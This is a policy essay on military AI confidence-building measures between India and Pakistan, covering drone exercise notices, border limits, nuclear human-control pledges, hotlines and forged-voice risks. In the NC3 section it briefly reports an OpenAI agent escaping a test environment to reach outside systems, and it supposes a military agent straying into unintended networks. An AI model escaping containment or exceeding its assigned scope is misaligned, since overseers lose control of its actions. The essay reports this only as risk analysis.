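India and Pakistan can announce a missile test in two sentences, but an army has no comparable event to announce when it gives its drones better targeting software. Researchers have proposed confidence-building measures for military AI since at least 2020, but the best-known result so far is a single sentence that the United States and China issued in November 2024.

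### Why software is hard to declare

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of the Center for a New American Security, compares AI to the internal combustion engine, a technology with many uses. Armies can use AI for recruitment as well as for finding targets, so a duty to announce every use would overwhelm the other side with trivial notices. An agreement would have to specify the uses that could alarm a rival, and most of those are hard to see.

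A software update might let a radio-controlled drone find and attack vehicles unaided, yet the drone would look the same on the runway and on radar. A description that its owner gave a rival could be out of date within days. Engineers can also improve a missile in secret, but a big change usually requires new hardware and then a flight test that others can watch, whereas they can test much of a drone's software in simulation.

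Software offers nothing like the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do not yet have a method whose results all experts would accept as proof of what a system will do.

Letting the other side examine the software would help less than it might seem. Inspectors would need to know what the program does, whether the drones carry it and whether they will still carry it next month. An inspector can check that a program is unchanged by computing its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. But the inspector has to trust the equipment that reads the drone's memory, and every routine update requires a new inspection. Inspectors also can't tell from a matching hash how the drone will behave.

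Test flights give some evidence of how often a drone misbehaves. If it misbehaves on a fraction p of its flights, the chance of n faultless flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, inspectors would need to watch about 3,000 faultless flights. They would have to start again after an update, and the result would hold only for the kinds of terrain, weather and jamming that the flights had covered. The owner could also cheat by installing software that recognises a test, as Volkswagen did in millions of diesel cars that cut pollution only during official emissions tests.

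Openness also carries military risks. A rival who learns that a drone finds tanks by their heat can put out heated decoys. A rival with a copy of the model could keep testing images until it found some that fool it. Scharre and Horowitz add that even sharing good testing methods could help a rival build better weapons, so a government would have to decide whether it fears a rival's drones more when they are reliable or when they are unreliable.

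One proposal is to make rules about conduct, because a neighbouring state can often see where a drone flies and whether it shoots, but cannot read its code.

### What researchers have proposed

Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney suggested in 2020 that the leading AI countries should use CBMs to be more open about their military research. The CNAS report followed with a much longer list of ideas, which Scharre and Horowitz offered for study without endorsing them. The most developed idea is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would set rules for how such systems behave when they meet, mainly in the air and at sea. It could also require each side to share information about deployments in disputed areas and to consult the other's military when questions arise.

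Scharre and Horowitz also draw on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. Captains were out of contact for weeks, so their governments needed rules that would work without further orders. A drone that has lost its radio link also has to act without new orders. One possible rule is that no autonomous system fires unless another fires first. If both sides followed this rule, neither would start a fight, provided their systems could recognise an attack correctly. But a drone that mistook a flare for a missile would fire first, and the rule would then allow the other side's drone to fire back.

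Prize law also shows how such rules can fail. In the First World War, submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule for drones would probably fail in the same way if following it meant losing the drones.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also favour rules about behaviour. They think governments are unlikely to give up whole categories of AI that might bring an advantage. In a later SIPRI report, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) recommends starting from what AI does in particular weapons and sensors. Technical journals and manufacturers disclose a fair amount about this, but China and India have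 published little about their policies on AI in nuclear forces.

A meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders in Rome on 16 July 2026 called for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems. In the most recent of the main proposals, the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argued that governments could take smaller steps while negotiating the treaty. They could exchange their national principles on human control, give notice of exercises with autonomous systems and agree on how to communicate about AI incidents.

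In May 2024 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) asked officials from a range of countries to score possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and likely impact. The average scores, which Puscas published in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, give some evidence of which measures governments would accept. Some of the scores appear below.

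| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The officials were keenest on a step that each government can take alone, although they expected talks and agreed principles on dangerous uses to have more impact. The scores are only a rough guide to South Asia, because Puscas did not name the participating countries and a different group might have answered differently. UNIDIR's list also did not include advance notice of exercises.

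Puscas warns about schemes that rely on governments to report on themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to fill in forms about their activities, but many don't, and some make mistakes because officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate. Scientific advances have also threatened to make the forms obsolete. A form about AI would probably become outdated sooner, and a rival could easily take an honest mistake for a lie.

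### Notice of an exercise with autonomous drones

The missile-test form could be the basis for the kind of exercise notice Gryazin suggests. The right-hand column of this table is an illustration that no government has signed or proposed.

| | Missile-test notice, 2005 | Drone-exercise notice (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Flight test of a land- or sea-launched surface-to-surface ballistic missile | Exercise in which 20 or more uncrewed military aircraft fly at once |
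| Timing | At least three days' notice of a five-day window | At least seven days' notice of a window of up to ten days |
| Place | Only a promise to respect the distance limits | Coordinates of the exercise area, all of it at least 50 km from the border and the Line of Control |
| What the system will do unaided | No entry | Navigate and avoid collisions |
| Weapons | No entry | None live |

A completed notice could still be two sentences long: "India will fly 60 uncrewed military aircraft, some without operators steering them, between 5 and 9 April 2027 in the area marked below. They will carry no live weapons and stay at least 50 km from the international boundary and the Line of Control."

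The duty to give notice depends on the number of aircraft, not on how autonomous they are. Pakistan might be able to count drones in the air, but it could not tell whether anyone was steering them. If the duty applied only to autonomous systems, either army could avoid it by putting an officer in front of a screen and calling the whole swarm remotely piloted. Counting aircraft would also cover some exercises that use little or no AI, but a few unnecessary notices would do little harm.

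Pakistan could compare the notice with satellite images and radar data, though its radars might not pick up much. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar on a 20-metre mast at the border cannot detect a drone 50 km away unless the drone is flying above about 60 metres, and even then small drones give a weak echo. Pakistan might therefore never discover that India had failed to announce an exercise. The same weakness makes cruise missile tests hard to cover. Moving the exercises closer to the border would make them easier to check but also more alarming.

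An army that wanted to avoid giving notice could fly 19 drones at a time or describe the flights as a manufacturer's trials. It could also announce a dull exercise properly, hold it, and install more aggressive software the following week. Pakistani analysts might then judge Indian drones' abilities by the announced exercises, when the army had rehearsed its more advanced tactics in simulators. A notice also would not guarantee that the drones returned to base afterwards, and Pakistan worried about Brasstacks because a large exercise might turn into an attack. Still, a notice would give a radar crew that saw a swarm on 6 April a harmless explanation to consider.

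### Distance limits near the border

Scharre and Horowitz suggest making some areas off limits to autonomous systems, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes and places where territorial claims overlap. They see an obvious difficulty with disputed land, because a government may feel that keeping its forces out would weaken its claim. The idea should work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have rules for keeping their forces apart. The Line of Control comes fairly close, since both armies know where it runs and the 1991 airspace agreement already bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 km of it.

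The two sides would need to exchange only a map, a distance and perhaps a list of aircraft types. Compliance would be easier to check than with any other measure in this section, because the rule is about where an aircraft is. But a neighbour still could not tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one. The CNAS report considers marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, much as a fighter pilot may tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Unlike visible missiles, however, these marks would prove nothing about a drone's software. Even marks applied in good faith could mislead, since operators have sometimes misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were. It would be simpler to apply the limit to all uncrewed military aircraft above a certain weight.

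The right distance depends partly on how long it takes to deal with a fault. At 200 km/h, a drone covers 10 km in three minutes and 50 km in 15. Three minutes is very little time for an operator to notice that a drone has stopped responding, try to regain control and warn the other side. Engineers can program a drone to turn back at a boundary, but it needs a position fix to do so, and in a crisis both armies may be jamming satellite navigation. A wide zone would therefore be much safer than a narrow one.

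India would probably refuse a wide zone. Saalman found that official Indian statements on military AI are largely about securing the country's borders against incursions and terrorism, often with uncrewed systems. A 50 km limit would rule out much of what India says it wants the technology for. An exemption for unarmed surveillance drones would make the rule more acceptable, but Pakistani soldiers would then have to judge from a distance whether a drone was armed.

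Small quadcopters would be the easiest way to break the rule. Soldiers can launch them by hand, few radars can detect them, and smugglers and militants can fly them too, so either government could deny owning a particular one. The limit could also give false comfort about a large attack. A loitering munition with a range of several hundred kilometres can take off far behind the line, and the other army would see nothing unusual near the border until the weapon was on its way. If it had no radio link, its owner could not call it back even if the two governments agreed a ceasefire after its launch.

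### Declarations that humans will decide on nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments had held talks on AI that May. Gryazin calls the commitment an encouraging precedent but notes that the leaders did not define how it should work in practice.

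The most important gap is that "the decision" does not clearly cover the use of AI to detect an attack, select targets or recommend a response. Su and colleagues found that governments also differ over what human control means. For some it may mean that a person must approve each action ("in the loop"), and for others that a person supervises and can intervene ("on the loop"). In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further than the joint sentence by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. China has since become vaguer. In a November 2025 white paper it returned to an older formula about human control of "relevant weapon systems", according to Saalman.

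It matters what informs the decision, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is only about 1 per cent likely to be real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. The person in charge therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a computer report of incoming American missiles, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more of them.

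A leader who approved a launch because a screen showed an attack would satisfy the wording of the 2024 statement. European Leadership Network commentary sets a higher minimum, under which decision-makers should know which assessments come from AI, be able to question them, and have the time and authority to ignore them. These conditions are hard to meet when a missile can fly from Islamabad to Delhi in about six minutes. Advising a leader how far to trust an AI system is also hard, because there have been too few nuclear crises to provide good training data.

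India and Pakistan could exchange a declaration of this kind without changing anything that either is known to be doing. India came close to making one in 2003, when it announced that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The retired Indian general Prakash Menon has argued that India should declare that it will not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously.

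The rivals also could not check each other's declarations. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might secretly build a system to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic system of this kind, called Perimeter. Scharre and Horowitz think cheating would do little damage, because most states would sign only if the promise matched what they already did. This is reasonable, but it means the declaration would change little. Its value would be that a future government would have to explain itself if it wanted to go back on the promise.

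Officials from some countries without nuclear weapons object to such declarations altogether. They worry that promising human control implies that a human decision to use nuclear weapons would be legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this objection led the United States to drop the principle of human control from a political declaration on military AI in 2023, while it was seeking other governments' support.

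The greater danger for India and Pakistan is that a declaration would draw attention away from warning systems. Some analysts believe India is building the ability to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy a long-range radar. If either country moved toward launch on warning and relied on AI to interpret the radar data, its leaders would still formally control the decision to launch but would have very little time to make it.

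A related ban might be slightly easier to check. The CNAS report suggests forbidding nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft and submarines that, unlike missiles, are meant to return to base. Inspectors could look for a cockpit, although they would still need to know whether an aircraft without one carried nuclear weapons.

### A ban on using AI against NC3

Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI systems "must never be used to target nuclear command, control and communications systems", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026).

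Protecting nuclear command and early-warning systems is a sensible aim, because a government that cannot see what is happening or reach its own forces may assume that a nuclear attack has begun. India has as much reason as Pakistan to want this protection, because it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and so needs a command system that can survive an attack and order retaliation. AI makes such systems easier to strike. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers.

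The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities is a partial precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. But the agreement applied to peacetime encounters between their forces and did not mention AI.

The parties to an AI ban could not exchange lists of protected sites, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear installations, because a list of command bunkers and communication links would be extremely useful to an attacker. They could exchange only the promise and perhaps a general definition of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They would need to negotiate even the definition, since in China the term refers mainly to software used in command systems, while the American definition also covers planning, decision-making and managing forces.

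"Target" is ambiguous too. It clearly covers a drone attack on a command post. It might also cover a program that finds the command post in satellite images, which an intelligence agency would be very reluctant to give up. Even a victim that had traced a cyberattack might be unable to show that AI helped write the code. An attacker could also claim to have been aiming at something else, because the radars and communication lines that serve conventional forces may also serve nuclear forces. In May 2025 India struck air defences inside Pakistan, though as far as anyone knows it did not mean to blind Pakistan's nuclear command.

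AI could also break the ban without anyone deciding to. Gryazin mentions a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, but notes that this does not show such an agent could enter a nuclear command network. Still, an agent a military sent into an ordinary enemy network might move into a connected one that its operators knew nothing about, and a promise not to "target" NC3 would not obviously cover that.

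A ban on attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by any means would be better than one limited to AI. An ordinary missile aimed by a person would do the same damage and cause the same panic, and under the broader ban the victim would not have to prove that AI was involved. Neither government could check the other's compliance with either version, so they should not rely on it too heavily or put off separating nuclear communications from conventional ones and protecting them better.

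### What India and Pakistan have said

Pakistan has been more willing than India to support international texts on military AI. It endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a set of principles supported by 63 countries at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The blueprint calls for human control over nuclear weapons use. India endorsed neither the blueprint nor the call to action from the first summit in 2023. In December 2023 Pakistan voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, while India was one of four countries to vote against it.

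India and Pakistan want different things from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Pakistan wants a binding treaty, and argued in a 2023 proposal cited by Puscas that CBMs make sense alongside legal rules but cannot replace them. India told the same forum in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential, but proposed counting a weapon as fully autonomous only if no human takes part in identifying, selecting or engaging a target. It also wanted any framework to exclude uncrewed vehicles, along with weapons already in use that have a human in or on the loop. If India took the same view in talks with Pakistan, the drone notice and the border limit would be difficult to negotiate.

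Both countries spoke at the Security Council debate on 24 November 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). Shah called for humans to keep control of decisions on nuclear use, and for "measures of restraint and confidence-building" to deal with miscalculation and shorter decision times.

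India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, called for human judgement and oversight to remain central when armed forces use AI, according to webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026). News Today's *India calls for human oversight as AI reshapes modern warfare* (2026) reported that India gave the same importance to international law and national sovereignty. The ambassador also warned about terrorists using new technologies and about hacking during conflicts, according to IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026).

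The two governments could therefore both sign a sentence about human judgement in war, but they would find it harder to agree on one about nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that India had not yet taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear forces, and Indian envoys to the UN had refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

India and Pakistan would also have to agree on where to hold talks. Shah wanted AI discussed in UN forums open to every country, while a notice about drones near the Line of Control concerns only their two armies. Pakistan's call for confidence-building is the closest either government has come to proposing such talks, but Shah addressed it to the whole council, and neither government is publicly known to have proposed an AI measure to the other.

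## Hotlines, and what AI would change about them

India and Pakistan can give notice of a missile test or a drone exercise through diplomats days ahead, but they need hotlines when something happens without warning. The most important is the military line between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs). AI could make such calls more necessary, because machines may do things neither side intended, but also less trustworthy, because software can now imitate a general's voice.

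### Who calls whom

| Line | Offices it connects | How often they use it | Usual business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGMO line, 1971 | Army headquarters in New Delhi and Rawalpindi | Staff officers weekly, usually on Tuesdays; the generals themselves when something serious happens | Firing and infiltration across the Line of Control, ceasefires |
| Foreign secretaries' line, agreed in 2004 | The two foreign ministries | No published schedule | Misunderstandings that could raise nuclear risks |
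| Maritime link, 2005 | Indian Coast Guard and Pakistan Maritime Security Agency | As incidents arise | Arrested fishermen, search and rescue, pollution |

The Indian and Pakistani armies agreed in 1990 to use the hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) every week, even if only to exchange routine information. Weekly use keeps the officers in practice and reveals faults in the line. A DGMO can order units to hold their fire but needs political approval for anything bigger. The two DGMOs almost certainly had that approval when they announced in February 2021 that they would restore the ceasefire along the Line of Control. India had counted more than 5,000 violations the year before, and after the announcement firing nearly stopped.

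Little is publicly known about the equipment. In 2024 the Stimson Center called for encryption, which suggests that the DGMO line may not have had any. Indian officers refer to sending "hotline messages" as well as making calls, so the line probably carries some written or dictated text.

The foreign secretaries are closer to their prime ministers than the DGMOs are, and their line would suit an incident that did not involve the army, but there is little public evidence that they use it. The maritime link is modestly useful. In December 2024, rescue centres in Mumbai and Karachi stayed in contact while the Indian Coast Guard saved 12 sailors from a sunken Indian cargo vessel inside Pakistan's search-and-rescue zone. The link does not include the navies, which is one reason diplomats ended up handling the warship collision of September 2026.

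India and Pakistan have other hotlines, including one between the prime ministers and several between local commanders on the Line of Control. CSIS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia* (2004), a report by former officials and experts from India, Pakistan and the United States, found that the two countries had used their hotlines unevenly, and the DGMO line most consistently.

### The calls of May 2025

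Most of what is known about the DGMO contacts during the fighting comes from Indian and Pakistani officials, who had reasons to make their own side look stronger. The times below are in Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Time | Event | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 May, about 01:05–01:30 | India strikes nine sites | Both governments confirm the strikes; India gives the times |
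| Soon afterwards | India's DGMO tries to explain the strikes to his counterpart, who refuses to talk and warns of a severe response | India's DGMO |
| 7–9 May | India asks for a ceasefire, and Pakistan replies that it will talk after it has retaliated | Pakistan's military spokesman |
| 10 May, 12:37 | Pakistan's High Commission asks India's foreign ministry to arrange a call between the DGMOs | India's foreign ministry |
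| 15:35 | The DGMOs speak and agree to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea | India gives the time; both governments confirm the ceasefire |
| 17:00 | The ceasefire takes effect | India's foreign secretary |
| About 17:30 | President Trump announces the ceasefire on social media | Public post |
| Evening | Drones and firing continue, and each side accuses the other of violations | Both governments, with reporters hearing explosions in Srinagar |
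| 11 May | India sends a hotline message threatening to respond to any further violations | India's DGMO |
| 12 May, 17:00 | The DGMOs speak again, five hours later than planned, and agree to consider reducing troops near the border | Indian Army |

India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, had proposed the ceasefire. Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, denied that Pakistan had asked for one. The two accounts may partly describe the same messages. India told Pakistan on 7 May that it did not want the fighting to escalate, and a Pakistani officer could easily have taken that as a request to stop.

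The only reported disruption is the three-hour wait on 10 May, during the worst fighting in decades. According to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan at first had technical difficulty connecting the hotline, and the two sides then set the time according to when Ghai was available. An embassy had to arrange the call because the line, which the armies use every week, didn't connect.

Foreign governments were also involved. Vice President JD Vance telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi on the night of 9 May, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and to both foreign ministers. A Saudi minister visited both capitals. Trump said that the United States had mediated the ceasefire, for which Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. It seems likely that American pressure helped persuade one or both governments to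 stop fighting, and that the DGMOs then worked out when and where. Rubio also announced that the two governments would hold talks at a neutral site, but India rejected the idea and the talks never took place.

The hotline did little to slow the escalation between 7 and 10 May, because at least one side did not yet want to stop. It may still have helped to contain the conflict, as some of McClafferty's interviewees thought. It was most clearly useful at the end, when both armies needed to stop at the same minute, and over the next two days, when the ceasefire might have broken down.

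### The proposal for risk reduction centres

The 2004 CSIS group proposed that India and Pakistan each set up a nuclear risk reduction centre, staffed around the clock and linked to the other by secure text, with voice and video as extras. The group included a former Indian director general of military operations, a former Pakistani army chief and a former foreign secretary from each country. The group modelled the centres on those that Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement and later used for their missile notices.

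The South Asian centres would have handled more kinds of message. They would have sent the notices that existing agreements required, such as those for large exercises. They would also have sent "special messages" about anything else the other side might misread, including hijackings, cruise missile tests, large explosions, or an exercise that had strayed from its planned route. Either side could also have used them to ask about something odd it had seen on the other's territory.

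That last function would be especially useful for AI. A duty to report an incident works only if the system's owner knows one has happened, and the neighbour may well notice first. The 2005 missile agreement has no such procedure for asking questions.

CSIS preferred written messages because they leave less room for misunderstanding, and wanted standard forms wherever possible. Officials would have found it harder to design forms for accidents, which vary, but they could at least have marked each message as urgent or routine, and as a notice or a question. The centres would also have kept records of past messages and rehearsed together for emergencies, such as a missile test going off course.

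The cost was small. The group estimated that a dedicated cable for text and voice would cost each government $10,000–50,000 a year, and a satellite channel with video about $560,000, both in 2004 prices. Staff would have cost more. Filling one post around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once leave and training are included.

India and Pakistan never set up the centres, and neither government has fully explained why in public. They may have preferred a simpler measure. The group submitted its report just before official talks on nuclear CBMs, and in June 2004 those talks produced the foreign secretaries' hotline. Its stated purpose, to prevent misunderstandings and reduce nuclear risks, was much the same as that of the centres, but it didn't require their staff, forms or joint exercises. India had resisted a clause on regular contacts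 in 1988 because it might lead to inspections, and may have had similar doubts about a permanent institution. The group also acknowledged that either side might use the centres to spread disinformation or gather intelligence, and that another channel could produce confusing duplicate messages. Each government would also have had to decide whether diplomats or soldiers ran its centre.

The proposal had a weakness that matters for AI. For sensitive incidents, the staff would have had to wait for senior officials to decide whether to send a message. Even a well-equipped centre could therefore have sent nothing for hours while ministers argued. Working hotlines did not ensure a prompt explanation after the BrahMos accident of 2022.

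### When machines act faster than officers can talk

On 10 May 2025, 178 minutes passed between Pakistan's request for a call and the call itself, and the ceasefire took effect 85 minutes later. A drone travelling at 200 km/h would have flown about 590 km before the generals spoke. Automated cyber operations could move much faster. If each side had a program that answered the other's last move within ten seconds, the two programs could have made over 1,000 moves in that time.

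A better telephone would save some of that time, but most of it goes into finding the right people and getting them to agree. The DGMOs could save more by agreeing in advance on what specific short messages mean. For example, they could define a "pause" message that would commit both armies to stopping certain automated operations for 30 minutes while senior officers talked. Duty officers would need the authority to send it and act on it without a general's approval. No government is known to have proposed this for India and Pakistan.

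Neither army could be sure that the other had paused. A side that was losing could use the pause to move its forces, and a general who suspected this would ignore the message. The pause would have to exclude air defences, since no commander will switch those off at an enemy's request, but automated air defences are among the systems most likely to fire at the wrong target.

Another remedy, which does not depend on the hotline, is for each army to program its automated systems to stop unless an officer renews their orders at fixed intervals. If officers must renew every 20 minutes, an operation will end no more than 20 minutes after they decide to stop it, and after ten minutes on average. This would work even for a drone that had lost its radio link, but it would also tempt the enemy to jam the link to make the drones stop. An army at war would probably set a long interval or turn the feature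 off.

Both remedies would be easier to arrange for surveillance drones and cyber operations in peacetime than for weapons in a war. Those peacetime uses still include many cases in which a machine could start a crisis.

### Forged voices and messages

India and Pakistan have already had a crisis over a forged call made without AI. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. Mukherjee denied making the call, but Pakistan's information minister said it had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. The newspaper Dawn reported that Zardari's aides had skipped the usual checks because of the tension. It later reported that the caller was a militant with a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison.

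Imitating a particular person is now much easier. Software can copy a voice from a few seconds of recording, and the televised briefings that Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, gave in May 2025 contain far more than that. During the fighting that month, a doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that Pakistan had lost two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets repeated it. That summer, an impostor used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

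An outsider can't simply dial into a dedicated line between two headquarters, so the DGMO line is safer than the telephone Zardari answered. Weekly calls also gave some protection, because the officers learned each other's voices, but a familiar voice is no longer strong evidence of who is calling. The risk of impersonation is greatest when the dedicated line fails and officials fall back on embassies, mobile phones and foreign intermediaries, as Pakistan had to do in part on 10 May.

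The simplest remedy is for the person who receives a surprising call to hang up and ring the other office on a number already on file. This takes a minute or two and would almost certainly have exposed the 2008 hoax. It depends on officials following the rule when they are most frightened, which Zardari's aides did not do. It also fails if the line is down or an attacker can redirect calls.

Authenticated text gives stronger protection. In one common method, the two offices share a secret key. The sender runs the message and the key through a mathematical function that produces a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the tags match. A forger without the key would have to guess the tag, and each guess at a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of success. Every message also needs a number and a time, so that nobody can record a genuine message and pass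 it off as new during a later crisis.

India and Pakistan could do all of this, and CSIS noted in 2004 that authentication and encryption were already available. The two countries would need equipment that both trusted. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1963, when they set up the first Moscow–Washington hotline, which carried only text. They bought cipher machines from Norway and delivered the keys through their embassies. India and Pakistan could hand over new keys every 1 January, when their diplomats already meet to exchange lists of nuclear sites.

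If the two sides authenticate messages with a shared key, the receiver could also have written the message, so neither side could prove to anyone else who sent it. A digital signature removes this doubt, because only the sender holds the key that creates it. But a government might not want to give its rival a signed admission that one of its drones had malfunctioned, because the rival could publish it. A shared key may therefore suit confidential messages better.

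Authentication shows only that a message came from somebody with the right key, not that it is true or that the sender had permission to send it. A forgery signed with a stolen key would be more convincing than an unsigned message. Authentication also wouldn't protect the public. If a fake video shows a general announcing an attack, the DGMOs can reassure each other within minutes, but crowds and television channels may already be demanding a response.

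### Officers who cannot explain what a system did

A hotline call about an accident usually begins with the question of what happened. If a conventional missile was involved, the officer may find out fairly quickly who launched it and where it was aimed. If an AI system caused the incident, its own operators may need days to work out why it acted, and perhaps they never will. A director general of military operations who says "we don't know" may be telling the truth, but the general on the other end has good reason to suspect evasion.

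A claim that a system malfunctioned is weak evidence, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest one way to make such a claim more credible. If governments had already shared safety test results and described known faults, an army could point to a fault it had disclosed before the incident. They add that such tests show only part of what a model can do, and an accident may well involve something nobody had tested. Disclosing a fault also shows a rival how to trigger it, so armies would probably share only old or minor problems.

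Putting technical staff on duty is more practical. An engineer who knew the system could read its logs, say whether it was still running and help switch it off. The DGMO could then tell the other side what had stopped, even before anyone knew the cause. The other side may be able to confirm some of this, for instance by seeing drones turn back. By the staffing arithmetic above, keeping one engineer on duty around the clock would take about five people in each country, but five engineers could not know every system an army uses. They would need permission to call, at any hour, the units and companies that know the other systems, and a foreign company might refuse to tell them much.

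The engineers should probably brief the duty officer, who could send a short agreed text, rather than speak on the line themselves. A frank technical answer could reveal a weakness or admit liability, and officials who fear that will keep the engineers away from the line. Joint rehearsals of the kind CSIS proposed would help both sides accept "cause not yet known" as a normal first message.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

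The only comparable arrangement for AI is between the United States and China, and it is still mostly a plan.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed, more vaguely, that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry did not mention a hotline. But the planned dialogue would still end a two-year gap in official talks on AI risks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

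The United States and China agreed in September to set up an incident channel for AI. Their economic officials discussed one in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. Both governments soon published statements that went a little further. The nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establish a dialogue, with another exchange in November, and record an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The article's headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but neither quoted text makes that comparison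 or specifies whether the channel will carry voice or writing.

China also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments therefore seem to be planning separate arrangements for AI incidents and military crises, although a malfunctioning military drone would fall under both.

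By mid-November the United States and China had still not said who would staff the AI channel, which incidents they would report or how the other side should respond to an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In October 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the November talks needed to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if a government failed to report. It is unclear whether those talks took place.

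Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on AI safety, but no official text appears to confirm one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is one participant's account, and it does not specify what taking part would mean.

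MacCarthy and Schonander argued in July that the dialogue should stick to exchanging technical methods, and that a formal crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than the next phase could deliver. The governments have now agreed to the channel but, as far as anyone knows, not to the red lines, so this caution looks partly justified. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a practical failure that India and Pakistan could repeat. The United States sent mainly technical experts to the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. An AI hotline with an engineer at one end and a diplomat at the other would have the same problem, and much less time to resolve it.

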